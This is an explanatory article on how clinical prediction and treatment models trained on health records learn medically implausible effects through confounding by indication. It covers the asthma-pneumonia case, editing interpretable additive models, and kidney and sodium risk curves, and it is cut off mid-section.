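# Checking learned clinical treatment models against medical knowledge

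## How treated patients mislead a model

Clinical treatment models are computer models that researchers fit to the histories of past patients to guide the care of new ones. Some predict how likely a patient is to die or fall seriously ill. Others estimate how much a drug would help, or recommend a treatment. Most are trained on *health records*, the data that hospitals and clinics collect during ordinary care rather than in experiments. Most hospitals in the United States now run predictive models inside their record systems.

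Clinical treatment models sometimes learn things that contradict medical knowledge. One may learn that asthma protects people with pneumonia, another that a drug known to save lives raises the risk of death. The cause is usually the data rather than a programming mistake. Clinicians were already treating the patients in the records, and they treated the sickest most intensively, so the data mix the effects of illness with the effects of care.

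### What health records contain

According to the scoping review *Inherent Bias in Electronic Health Records*, a typical record includes demographics, progress notes, a list of problems, medications, vital signs, past medical history, immunisations, laboratory data and radiology reports. Intensive care produces far more data. In *TWICE*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) assembled the intensive care records of one Massachusetts health system, which contained 959 million time-stamped events from about 185,000 hospital stays, or about 5,000 per stay.

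Almost every entry in a health record exists because somebody decided to measure, prescribe or write something down, so a model fitted to these records learns about clinicians' decisions as well as patients' bodies. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) examined the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of 272 common laboratory tests, whether a clinician had ordered the test was associated with the patient's odds of surviving three years, regardless of the result. For 118 of the 174 tests where the study compared the two, the timing of the order predicted survival better than the result did. Sicker patients also have longer records. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) sorted 10,000 anaesthesia patients by a standard scale of physical health. Patients in class 4 had about five times as many days with laboratory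 results as the healthy patients in class 1, and nearly seven times as many days with medication orders.

### Risk models, effect estimates and policies

A *risk model* predicts the chance of an outcome, such as death, from patient characteristics like age, blood pressure, diagnoses and test results. A hospital might use one to decide which patients to admit.

A *treatment-effect estimate* is an estimate of how much a treatment changes an outcome compared with an alternative. Nobody can observe both outcomes in a single patient, since the same person cannot take a drug and go without it at the same time. Researchers have to use other patients to estimate what would have happened under the option the patient did not receive.

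A *treatment policy* is a rule for choosing which treatment to give in each patient state. For example, doctors may follow a policy of starting a vasopressor, a drug that raises dangerously low blood pressure, when a patient's pressure has stayed low despite fluids. A computer can learn a policy from patient records by estimating which choices seem to have led to better outcomes, but any errors about the effects of treatments carry over into its recommendations.

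A risk model alone does not estimate the effect of treatment. People still use risk models to choose treatments, and this causes many of the problems.

### Plausibility and accuracy

An *implausible effect* is a learned effect whose direction, size or shape conflicts with well-supported medical knowledge. The direction is wrong if asthma appears to lower the risk of dying from pneumonia. The size is wrong if a routine drug appears to prevent nine deaths in ten. The shape is wrong if predicted risk rises as kidney function worsens but then drops among the patients with the worst kidney function.

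A *plausibility check* is any procedure that compares what a model has learned with medical knowledge from outside its training data. Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues (2011) give a simple example in *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records*. They used a New York hospital's electronic records to try to repeat a 1997 study that had sorted pneumonia patients into five classes of severity and reported the death rate in each. Across 18,715 cases, the supposedly healthiest class died at almost twice the rate of the next. A manual review of the charts explained this medically implausible result. Many of the patients did not have pneumonia, and some had died in the emergency department before staff could document much, so their sparse records made them look healthy. Stricter entry criteria brought the death rates into line with the 1997 figures but discarded about nine cases in ten.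 The researchers noted that without the older study, it would have been hard to tell whether to trust either result.

Coding errors, missing values, small samples and records cut off early can also produce implausible results. Researchers look for these problems by reading the model, searching it automatically, asking clinicians, building medical rules into the model, or comparing its estimates with *randomised trials*, experiments that assign treatment by chance.

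Developers usually test a model by setting aside some patients, fitting the model to the rest, and measuring how well it predicts the outcomes of the patients set aside. They check *discrimination*, which is whether the patients who died had higher predicted risks than those who lived, and *calibration*, which is whether about ten in every hundred patients with a predicted risk of 10% die. But the held-out patients were treated in the same wards by the same doctors, so if good care lowered a group's risk in the training data, it lowered that group's risk in the test data too. A model can therefore predict the outcomes of held-out patients very well and still be dangerous as a guide to care.

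### An invented example: asthma that looks protective

Suppose that asthma raises pneumonia patients' risk of dying without intensive care from 12% to 20%. These invented figures are *untreated risks*, the risks patients would face without the care under consideration.

Now suppose that intensive care removes three quarters of the risk for anyone who receives it, and that doctors, who know asthma is dangerous, send 90% of the asthma patients there and only 10% of the others. The *observed risk*, the risk seen in the records after whatever care patients received, follows from one line of arithmetic:

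observed risk = untreated risk × (1 − share treated × fraction of risk removed)

That gives 20% × (1 − 0.9 × 0.75) = 6.5% for asthma patients and 12% × (1 − 0.1 × 0.75) = 11.1% for the others.

| | With asthma | Without asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated risk of death | 20% | 12% |
| Risk with intensive care | 5% | 3% |
| Share receiving intensive care | 90% | 10% |
| Observed risk of death | 6.5% | 11.1% |

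In the records, asthma patients die a little over half as often as everyone else. With the other figures fixed, asthma starts to look protective once about 59% of asthma patients receive intensive care, so the reversal does not require a rate as high as 90%.

A model that predicts 6.5% and 11.1% is correct for these records, and would be correct for new patients given the same care. But patients will be harmed if the hospital takes 6.5% to mean that asthma patients can safely go home. Without intensive care, their risk returns to 20%, and 200 of every 1,000 die instead of 65. Researchers have found this pattern in real pneumonia data. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) describes the general error as confusing patients whose risk is inherently low with patients whose risk is low because routine treatment works.

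### Predictions made under existing care

*The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, 2025) explains why such a prediction cannot settle a treatment decision. A patient deciding whether to start a treatment wants to know her risk with it and her risk without it, which the paper calls her *potential risks*. A model that ignores treatment instead estimates her risk "under current care", which holds only as long as doctors keep treating patients like her as they did in the training data. In the invented example, an asthma patient's potential risks are 5% with intensive care and 20% without it. The model's 6.5% is an average of the two, weighted by how often doctors gave intensive care to such patients.

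A high prediction is not much easier to act on. It may suggest that the patient needs more aggressive treatment than current care provides, but the model does not predict outcomes under that treatment.

The problem also occurs outside intensive care. British general practitioners use a model called QRISK3, which estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, to help decide who should start a statin. For that decision, they need to know the person's risk without a statin. Van Geloven and colleagues point out that QRISK3's developers did not account for people who started statins during the follow-up years. A patient may therefore get a low score partly because similar people later took the drug, and if a doctor withholds a statin because of that score, the patient's risk may be higher than predicted. Van Geloven and colleagues use the term "prediction paradox" for the wider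 problem that acting on predictions changes medical practice, when the predictions were only good for the old practice.

Monitoring a model's accuracy after a hospital adopts it does not always expose the harm. In the asthma example it would, but only after the deaths, because the group with the lower predicted risk would start dying more often than the other. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give less palliative radiotherapy because of its side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and gives the therapy only to patients with slow-growing tumours, who have the best outlook. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the centre has withdrawn treatment from the people it helped. They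 now die sooner, which widens the survival gap between the two groups and improves the model's discrimination.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is well calibrated on past data and remains so after doctors begin to act on it, then it was useless for their decisions. Any change in treatment that helped or hurt patients would have moved their outcomes away from the predictions. The proofs cover a deliberately simple setting, with one yes-or-no characteristic and a past policy of treating everybody or nobody, so they do not establish how often this happens in real hospitals. They still show that good accuracy, before or after adoption, does not guarantee that patients benefit.

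### An invented example: a drug that looks harmful

Treatment-effect estimates go wrong for a closely related reason. In another example with invented numbers, a drug cuts deaths by a quarter, from 40% to 30% in severe cases and from 10% to 7.5% in mild ones. There are 1,000 patients of each kind, and doctors give the drug to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones.

| | Received the drug | Deaths | Went without | Deaths |
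|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 800 | 240 (30%) | 200 | 80 (40%) |
| Mild cases | 200 | 15 (7.5%) | 800 | 80 (10%) |
| All patients | 1,000 | 255 (25.5%) | 1,000 | 160 (16%) |

The drug helps in both rows but looks deadly in the total because most of the people who took it were already severely ill, while most of those who didn't take it were not. Epidemiologists call this *confounding by indication*, a distortion that arises because the reason for giving a treatment (the indication) also affects the outcome.

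*Annotation-Assisted Learning of Treatment Policies From Multimodal Electronic Health Records* (2025) studied learned policies using data from 8,685 intensive care stays, in which 16.4% of the patients who received antibiotics died, compared with 11.0% of those who did not. The paper attributes this raw difference to confounding, since doctors give antibiotics to patients they suspect have sepsis or another severe infection. A model that did not adjust for this confounding would learn to withhold antibiotics from the patients who most need them.

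Risk models also have this distortion if their developers include treatment among the inputs. Van Geloven and colleagues tested PREDICT, a New Zealand model of five-year cardiovascular risk built from the records of more than 400,000 people. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, the model predicted a risk of 15%. When they changed only the medication input to "no", the prediction fell to 11%. A likely explanation is that people on the medication tend to have a history of high blood pressure, which raises their risk and which the model does not include, so the lower figure is not a reason for her to stop taking it. Fitting a model only to people who take no medication would not make 11% a reliable estimate of her untreated risk, because those people are generally healthier than she is.

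### Why adjustment often falls short

The standard remedy is to compare treated patients with similar untreated ones. In the invented drug example, this recovers the true effect because every patient's severity is known exactly. Among severe cases, 30% die with the drug and 40% die without it. Among mild cases, the rates are 7.5% and 10%. The two groups are equal in size, so averaging them gives a death rate of 18.75% with the drug and 25% without it.

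Suppose instead that the chart has severity wrong for one patient in five in each group, but doctors know the true severity and prescribe based on it. Among patients recorded as severe, 28.7% of those given the drug now die, compared with 25% of those not given it. Among patients recorded as mild, the figures are 18.8% and 11.8%. The drug still looks harmful in both groups, even though the analyst has adjusted for recorded severity.

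Something like this seems to happen with mechanical ventilation. *Confounder Detection via Treatment Intent* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2026) used three large intensive care databases to estimate ventilation's effect on hospital deaths among the patients who received it. After adjustment for age, sex, a standard score of organ failure and physiological signals, ventilation appeared to increase deaths by a clear margin in all three databases. Specialists would reject the idea that ventilation does more harm than good to the patients doctors choose to ventilate, even though ventilators can injure people. The paper treats the estimate as near-certain evidence that something important is missing from the data.

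The team then looked for what was missing. They formed 2,000 pairs of patients whose measurements suggested they were about equally likely to need a ventilator, though only one patient in each pair had received one. They used a language model to find which conditions in the clinical notes accounted for the difference. Of the 20 conditions that came up most often, they judged 17 to be highly plausible reasons for ventilating somebody, including pneumonia and fluid around the lungs. Yet adjusting for these did not change the estimate by a statistically significant amount. They suspect that the notes are incomplete. Even a condition as relevant as fluid around the lungs appears in only a minority of patients' notes, so whether the notes mention it may be a poor indicator of whether the patient had it.

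Adding variables can also do harm. During the COVID-19 pandemic, an analysis of the primary care records of more than 17 million British adults suggested that smokers were less likely to die of the disease. One likely reason, according to van Geloven and colleagues, is that the model adjusted for respiratory diseases, which smoking causes, and so removed part of smoking's harm from its estimate. The original researchers had warned against interpreting the result causally, but policymakers at first took it as evidence that smoking was protective, and France nearly left smokers out of its shielding policy.

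A better predictor doesn't solve the problem either. The model that Lyu and colleagues trained on their Massachusetts records generates possible futures for a patient, one event at a time. Across 19 prediction tasks, it did as well as the best of 144 models they had trained specifically for those tasks. They then added treatments to patients' records and had the model generate what came next. For patients with dangerously high potassium, adding an order for insulin, which lowers potassium, raised the predicted chance of a safer reading within four hours by 1.8 percentage points. Adding potassium chloride raised it by 1.3 points, even though it supplies more potassium. Adding a vasopressor, which raises blood pressure, made adequate blood pressure slightly *less* likely. Doctors start a vasopressor when blood pressure is low and not recovering, and the model appears to have learned to treat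 the order as a sign of that state. *FlatASCEND* (2026), which presents another generative model of patient records, reports a similar failure in which insulin was associated with higher blood sugar, because doctors prescribe it for high blood sugar.

The same experiment suggests where the distortion lies. The model reproduced the known side effects that Lyu and colleagues tested, such as low blood sugar after insulin, and it predicted almost no change in these readings from a stomach drug that should not affect them. Doctors seldom prescribe a drug for its side effects, so confounding by indication distorts those predictions less. It is worst for the problem the doctor was trying to treat. Some of what the doctor knew may be missing from the record, such as a suspicion that a damaged blood sample gave a falsely high potassium reading.

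Random assignment removes the link between the reason for a treatment and the outcome. If the invented drug had been assigned by coin flip, each arm would have had about 500 severe and 500 mild cases, and the death rates would have been about 18.75% and 25% without any adjustment. Van Geloven and colleagues therefore regard trials as the only setting in which purely predictive methods may yield potential risks. But trials are often small, they admit a narrow range of patients, and participants drop out or stop taking the treatment. Researchers who use ordinary records have to assume that the data include everything that influenced the doctors' decisions, and the ventilation and potassium results suggest that intensive care data often leave some of it out.

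## Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

Asthma has looked protective in hospital data, most famously in a 1990s project on pneumonia at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University. The researchers wanted to identify patients who could safely recover at home, which costs far less than a hospital stay and is usually more comfortable. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) compared eight models that used findings from around admission to predict whether a patient would die in hospital.

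Their data covered 14,199 adults with pneumonia who were discharged from or died in 78 American hospitals between July 1987 and December 1988. Clinical experts picked 46 of the more than 250 recorded characteristics, including age, asthma, blood pressure and chest X-ray findings. For many of these, the database held the most abnormal value from the first 48 hours in hospital, so early treatment could already have affected some values. The team fitted the models to 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

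One of the eight was a rule learner, a program that searches for statements of the form "if a patient has these features, predict this outcome". *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes how it worked. One of its rules labelled patients under 23 as low risk if their blood oxygen was above a certain level. A second program then chose which rules to keep, counting a death in the low-risk group as much worse than an unnecessary admission. When a death counted 30 times as much, the chosen rules labelled 35% of the test patients as low risk, and 1% of those patients died, which was about the death rate the clinicians on the project had wanted.

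### The asthma rule and the neural networks

Two decades later, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reported that the rule learner had also found that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The paper explained that doctors usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they did better than average. Neither of the 1990s papers mentions the asthma rule, but Rich Caruana, the first author of the 2015 paper, had worked on the original project.

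The rule mattered because the team hoped to test a model in a clinical trial, and the strongest candidate was a neural network. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums, and the one in the 1997 comparison had about 600 weights, none with a medical meaning of its own. Caruana and colleagues compare accuracy using the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On one set of pneumonia data, the neural networks had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression, a standard statistical method, had 0.77, but on the 14,199 patients the gap was only about 0.02.

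The team reasoned that if the rule learner had found the asthma pattern, the neural networks had too. They knew of several ways to correct it, such as leaving out the asthma patients, removing asthma from the inputs, or relabelling every asthma patient as having died. But they could not tell what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive care, and a network might then recommend sending them home. The team therefore decided to use only models that people could read, and chose logistic regression. This model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but its weight for each characteristic was visible, so the team could set the asthma weight to zero or make it positive.

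How much accuracy this decision gave up depends on the data. When Cooper and colleagues counted deaths among patients predicted to survive, all eight models came within one percentage point of each other. But a neural network was the best of 11 models in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), which used data from 2,287 patients treated in hospital or at home. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues argue that even small gains in accuracy are worth pursuing for such a common and costly disease.

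Cooper and colleagues recognized in the 1990s that their data was limited because it contained only hospital patients. They stated that they had to assume a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. If intensive care explains the asthma rule, that assumption is false for asthma patients. The ideal data would come from randomly assigning patients to home or hospital, but they rejected this as unethical because some severely ill people would end up at home.

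### How a generalized additive model works

The 2015 paper returned to the same 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% had died, with a type of model that is almost as easy to read as logistic regression. A *generalized additive model* adds up one separate curve for each patient characteristic:

log odds of death = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆)

Here x₁ might be the patient's age and f₁ the *risk curve* for age, which shows how age raises or lowers predicted risk. The number β₀ is the same starting point for every patient. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. In the 2015 model, the curves can bend or jump because the program builds them from many small decision trees.

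The model does its addition in *log odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds. The odds of death are the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving. A risk of 10.86% therefore means odds of about 0.12 and log odds of about −2.1. Adding 1 to the log odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7, whatever the patient's starting risk.

Caruana and colleagues also centre each curve by subtracting its average over the training patients, so a characteristic raises a patient's risk relative to the average if its score is above zero and lowers it if the score is below zero. Without the curves, the model would predict the same risk for everyone, equal to the death rate among the training patients, which was about 11.1%.

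Some characteristics matter in combination, so the paper also includes a version of the model with pairwise terms, written fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ), which a reader can view as heat maps. The program first fits the single curves, then looks for pairs that explain what the curves missed. It kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, for a total of 56 terms. One pair combines age with cancer. Risk rises with age in patients without cancer, but among cancer patients the term is highest for the youngest, possibly because they have had the disease since childhood.

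Making these models readable did not reduce their accuracy. The table gives their AUC on the pneumonia data and on a second task from the same paper, predicting which patients at a large hospital would return within 30 days.

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forests (many decision trees, averaged) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
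| LogitBoost (many decision trees, added in sequence) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Generalized additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Generalized additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The differences on the pneumonia data are small, and the 2015 comparison does not include a new neural network. Part of the additive model's gain over logistic regression comes from how it handles numbers such as age. The logistic model used ranges that medical experts had chosen, and when the researchers gave the additive model the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

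### Finding the asthma term and changing it

A reader checks the model one graph at a time. The asthma graph has two values, no and yes, and the score for yes is below zero, so having asthma lowers the predicted risk of death. This conflicts with the medical view that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so the reader asks why the patients with asthma in the data died less often. If the reason is the treatment they received, Caruana and colleagues offer two repairs. The reader can delete the asthma term, which sets its score to zero for everyone, or redraw its graph so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Because the graphs are centred, deleting a term does not raise or lower the model's predictions overall.

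Lengerich and colleagues later fitted additive models to the same data, in which a history of asthma reduced the odds of death by 20%, a change of about −0.22 in log odds. The age curve in the 2015 model adds about 0.35 at age 86, so an 86-year-old with average scores on everything else has log odds of about −2.1 + 0.35 = −1.75, or a risk of 15%. Subtracting a further 0.22 for asthma lowers the risk to 12%. This change is modest for one patient, but it could move many asthma patients below a risk cut-off for being sent home.

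The graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain had the same problem, which the 1990s project had not noticed. Lengerich and colleagues found that patients with chronic lung disease had 18% lower odds of death, and those with a history of chest pain had more than 30% lower odds, regardless of the type of model. Caruana's team suspected that these patients also got faster, more aggressive care, and proposed removing or editing both terms if further investigation confirmed this.

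The chest pain result may have a different explanation. Both later papers call the characteristic a history of chest pain, which suggests heart trouble, but the 1997 list of variables gives it as *pleuritic* chest pain, a sharp pain on breathing that comes from the lining of the lungs. This is usually a symptom of the current illness. Patients have to be alert enough to report it, so its presence may simply be a good sign. The models do include confusion and coma as inputs, but only as a yes or no. A reader who relied only on the label "history of chest pain" could correct this term for the wrong reason.

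The graphs also revealed a problem with missing data. The database recorded a test as zero both when the result was normal and when the chart did not mention it. Most patients have a zero for blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, and the model gives them a low risk. Caruana and colleagues take this to mean that doctors rarely order the test for patients who look healthy. About 91% of patients have a zero for heart rate, and the database has no values between 40 and 120, so the model's curve across the normal range is not based on any data.

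Reading a model's terms this way gets harder as models grow. The readmission model used 3,956 characteristics and had more than 4,400 terms. For each of three patients, the researchers looked only at the six terms that added most to the patient's risk. Sorting terms by importance helps, but an implausible term that affects a small group of patients may be far down the list. A term that lowers risk, as asthma did, would not appear among the terms that raise a patient's risk most.

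### Was intensive care the reason?

The intensive care explanation is plausible, but Caruana and colleagues give no admission figures for asthma patients and cite no study to support it. None of the 46 characteristics records treatment or a stay in intensive care, so the models could not adjust for either, and nobody can test the explanation with the data as the project prepared them. Lengerich and colleagues compared some other odd risk curves with treatment records, but they used data from a different hospital and a later period. In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), including Caruana, were more cautious, writing that researchers "suspect" earlier care is the reason.

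Later data from American hospitals do not fit the explanation well. Zein, Love and Erzurum (2017), in *Asthma is associated with a lower risk of sepsis and sepsis-related mortality*, studied people in hospital with pneumonia, urinary infections or skin infections. *Asthma Associated with Decreased Sepsis-Related Mortality* (Zein and Erzurum, 2017) summarises the results. The study compared 23,386 patients with asthma and 203,603 without in a national sample from 2012, leaving out current and former smokers. After adjustment for age, sex, income, race and other diseases, patients with asthma had 59% lower odds of dying in hospital. But they also had 20% lower odds of going to intensive care, and their stays were shorter and cheaper.

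Practice may have changed between 1988 and 2012, and the intensive care figure combines three kinds of infection. Still, if intensive care were the main reason for asthma patients' lower death rate, they should have been admitted to it more often. The apparent protection also held within each type of infection, and doctors have little reason to treat a skin infection more aggressively because the patient has asthma.

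*Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* looked at people with severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, who were all in intensive care. Those with stable asthma died within 28 days at about two thirds the rate of those without asthma. Patients having an acute asthma attack had four times the odds of dying in intensive care, but that estimate is very imprecise. The pneumonia models have a single yes-or-no input for asthma, which would average these two groups together.

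### Milder cases and missing diagnoses

Asthma can look protective even if neither asthma nor hospital treatment affects survival. In an invented example, 2,000 pneumonia patients have asthma and 2,000 do not. Half of each group have mild pneumonia, with a 2% risk of death, and half have severe pneumonia, with a 20% risk. Doctors admit every severe case. They are more careful with asthma patients, so they admit 80% of the mild cases with asthma but only 20% of those without it.

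| | With asthma | Without asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases admitted | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Mild cases admitted | 800 | 200 |
| Deaths among admitted patients | 216 | 204 |
| Death rate in hospital | 12% | 17% |

The asthma patients do better only because fewer of them were very ill. A model can adjust for severity only as far as the records describe it, and doctors see things that the records leave out.

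*Asthma and treatment with inhaled corticosteroids* followed about 7,300 people and found that roughly 4.4% of those with asthma went into hospital with pneumonia, compared with 1.4% of the others. The difference remained after adjustment for other risk factors. Asthma may make pneumonia more common or more severe, or doctors may admit asthma patients more readily. Data from the COVID-19 pandemic hint at readier admission. Healio's *Asthma associated with lower mortality among patients hospitalized for COVID-19* (2023) reports that hospital patients with asthma in Connecticut had lower scores for organ failure than those with no airway disease. But asthma was only slightly more common among hospital patients than in the state as a whole, which does not suggest that hospitals were admitting many extra asthma patients.

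*Allergic Airway Disease Prevents Lethal Synergy of Influenza A Virus-Streptococcus pneumoniae Coinfection* describes a clinical study of influenza by Myles and colleagues in which patients with asthma had milder outcomes than patients without it, even though they were more likely to arrive with severe breathing trouble. Pneumonia on admission was equally common in both groups. Milder illness on arrival would therefore not explain the milder outcomes of the patients with asthma.

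Record-keeping could also produce the pattern. The 1989 database uses the same entry for "no asthma" and "the chart does not mention asthma." A patient who arrives unconscious and dies within hours may never give a medical history, so some asthma patients who died may be counted as people without asthma. The national sample relied on billing codes, which may have a similar gap if hospitals are less likely to list mild asthma for patients with several more urgent problems. Misdiagnosis could also contribute, because an asthma attack can resemble pneumonia. If asthma attacks are less deadly than pneumonia, diagnosing them as pneumonia makes asthma look safer. Such errors do happen, as Hripcsak and colleagues found many patients without pneumonia in their New York data.

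### Could asthma really protect people?

Zein and Erzurum think part of the effect is biological. In asthma, some inflammatory defences are always active, and they suggest that this helps patients clear infections faster. Their data fit this idea but do not test it, and a 59% reduction in the odds of death seems very large for a chronic disease to produce. Selection and record-keeping probably account for at least some of the reduction.

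Steroids are another possible explanation, since many people with asthma take them every day to reduce inflammation. Myles and colleagues concluded that taking steroids before admission contributed to the milder influenza outcomes, though the benefit appeared only in patients with asthma. *Relationship between the Use of Inhaled Steroids for Chronic Respiratory Diseases* found no link between inhaled steroids and death or intensive care among 473 pneumonia patients with asthma or other chronic airway diseases. Only 10 of these patients died, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit. The steroid users were about twice as likely to be admitted to hospital, which is consistent with doctors being more cautious with them.

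Steroids that doctors start in hospital are even harder to judge from records. In *Impact of Corticosteroid Administration within 7 Days of the Hospitalization*, 875 of 3,519 Japanese patients with influenza pneumonia and respiratory failure received steroids early. They died in hospital more often than the others, but deaths within 30 and 90 days did not differ significantly. Doctors may have given steroids to sicker patients, and this confounding by indication could hide a benefit. Randomised trials avoid this problem, but a trial of steroids started after patients develop severe pneumonia would not show the effect of years of inhaler use beforehand.

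Age alone probably doesn't explain why asthma appears protective, because both the pneumonia models and the national sample adjust for it, but it may affect the size of the apparent protection. Among Spanish COVID-19 patients, *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality* found 27% lower odds of death with asthma at age 60 and over, but almost no difference in younger people. A broader review of seven studies, *Assessment of the Association of COPD and Asthma with In-Hospital Mortality*, found no clear difference in mortality between patients with and without asthma. COVID-19 is a different disease from the pneumonia of the 1980s, and the results of these studies are also affected by which patients are admitted to hospital.

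The evidence indicates that the pattern in the data is real, but its cause is uncertain, and the right correction depends on the cause. If intensive care kept asthma patients alive, their risk at home is higher than average and the asthma term should be above zero. If doctors admitted milder cases, or charts left out the diagnosis, a value near zero may be about right. If stable asthma or its treatment does protect people, deleting the term makes the model less accurate for them.

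### What remains after a deletion

Deleting a term removes only the effect the model had assigned to that term. The model also uses the number of diseases a patient has, and asthma is one of the ten diseases counted in the 1997 list. Asthma therefore raises a patient's disease count, which slightly raises predicted risk in the 2015 model when the count is low. The asthma term partly corrects for this, since asthma looked less dangerous than the typical disease on the list. The asthma graph alone therefore overstates how much asthma lowers the risk predicted by the whole model. After the term is deleted, the higher count remains, so a patient whose only other illness is asthma may have a slightly higher predicted risk than one with no other illness.

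The model also uses wheezing and chronic lung disease as inputs, and both are likely to be more common in people with asthma. When characteristics occur together, the fitting process divides a pattern among their curves, so the curves for wheezing and chronic lung disease may contain some of the same distortion. Setting the asthma term to zero does not change those curves.

Removing asthma from the data and retraining the model is riskier. Caruana and colleagues warn that retraining without a characteristic changes the curves of others correlated with it. The model could then use wheezing or lung disease as a substitute for asthma and reproduce much of the apparent protection, with no asthma graph to reveal it. The same could happen in a neural network, where it would be even harder to notice.

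Even with a corrected asthma term, every other curve still describes risk under hospital care, not the risk at home that matters for admission.

### Who chooses the new value?

The 2015 paper leaves the new value to "human expertise". Wang and colleagues built GAM Changer, which lets people without programming skills make such edits. The user opens a model in a web browser and selects part of a risk curve, then can drag, flatten or smooth it, make it only rise or only fall, or set it to zero. One panel shows how the edit changes the model's accuracy, and another shows which other characteristics are unusually common among the affected patients.

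The team tried the tool on the pneumonia data. A machine-learning researcher made the edits during a video call, after discussing them with a physician and two other researchers. They set the asthma effect to zero and called this a conservative choice, because one could argue that asthma patients should have a *higher* risk. They said further experiments would be needed to check the value.

The team also changed the age curve, which dropped sharply after 100. The drop might have come from the small number of patients over 100, or people who live that long might be unusually resilient. Without strong evidence of such resilience, the physicians did not want to risk denying care to very old people, so the team raised the curve to the level for slightly younger patients. The edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients loaded into the tool and reduced overall accuracy by 0.0004. The panel of related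 characteristics showed that women were over-represented among those 28.

Such a small loss is weak evidence of whether an edit is correct. Few patients are over 100, so edits for that age group barely affect overall accuracy. And if intensive care had lowered asthma patients' risk of dying, a correct repair of the asthma term would make predictions for hospital patients worse. Wang and colleagues accept that accuracy on such data is a secondary measure and that edited models need testing in the setting where people will use them.

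Some edits depend on values as well as medical facts. In a model for children with possible sepsis, the predicted risk fell at very low blood pressures, where many readings are probably errors. A physician on the team raised the predicted risk in that range because they preferred false alarms to missed cases. For prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm, the same team might edit in the other direction, according to the paper.

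People can disagree about whether to change even a simple curve. The researchers asked seven data scientists to try the tool on a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay a loan. The model predicted that people with very little debt were less likely to repay, and one suggested task was to raise their score. Five participants thought the original pattern made sense, since such people may have little experience with loans. Two of those five removed it anyway, one to simplify the curve and the other to avoid punishing people for having no debt. Another decided to keep it, and one wanted to ask a finance expert first. One participant worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want".

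GAM Changer addresses this worry by keeping a history of edits. For each edit, it saves the model's values, the time, an identifier and a message. It drafts the message automatically, and the user can rewrite it to explain the reason for the edit. Users can undo edits or return to an earlier version, and they must confirm every edit before saving the final model. An auditor can use the history to see how the asthma term changed. However, users do not have to give evidence for a change, and the editor's name appears only if someone types it into the message, as one of the data scientists did. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these safeguards cannot prevent harmful or malicious edits, and they call for guidelines on when and how to edit a model.

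## Kidney and sodium tests whose risk falls when it should rise

Caruana's team found the asthma effect by reading graphs one at a time. Lengerich and colleagues wrote a program that searches risk curves for two shapes that treatment tends to produce: sudden jumps, often at round numbers, and risk that rises and then falls as a test result gets worse.

The most striking examples come from two routine blood tests, creatinine and sodium, where the predicted risk of death falls at levels where doctors would expect it to be highest. Creatinine is a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys clear, so a high level usually means the kidneys are failing. High sodium usually means the body is short of water.

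The researchers used the 1980s pneumonia data and three successive releases of MIMIC, a collection of records from a Boston hospital. The releases run from the early 2000s to the 2010s. The researchers kept only patients who had been in intensive care, which left 24,509 hospital stays in MIMIC-II, 27,349 in MIMIC-III and 76,540 in MIMIC-IV. To make the datasets comparable, they used only characteristics available in at least two of them. They then predicted death with generalized additive models, the same type in which the asthma effect had appeared.

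### How treatment creates a jump or a peak

Suppose untreated risk rises by 5 percentage points for every milligram of creatinine per decilitre of blood (mg/dL), and dialysis, which cleans the blood by machine, brings anyone's risk to 12%. Untreated risk passes 12% at 2.4 mg/dL, so that is the best level to start dialysis. If doctors always start at exactly 4 mg/dL, observed risk climbs to nearly 20% and then drops suddenly to 12%. If they treat 4 as a rough guide, observed risk rises to a peak and then falls more gradually.

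| Creatinine (mg/dL) | Untreated risk | Share receiving dialysis | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 3 | 15% | 10% | 14.7% |
| 4 | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| 5 | 25% | 90% | 13.3% |
| 6 | 30% | 100% | 12% |

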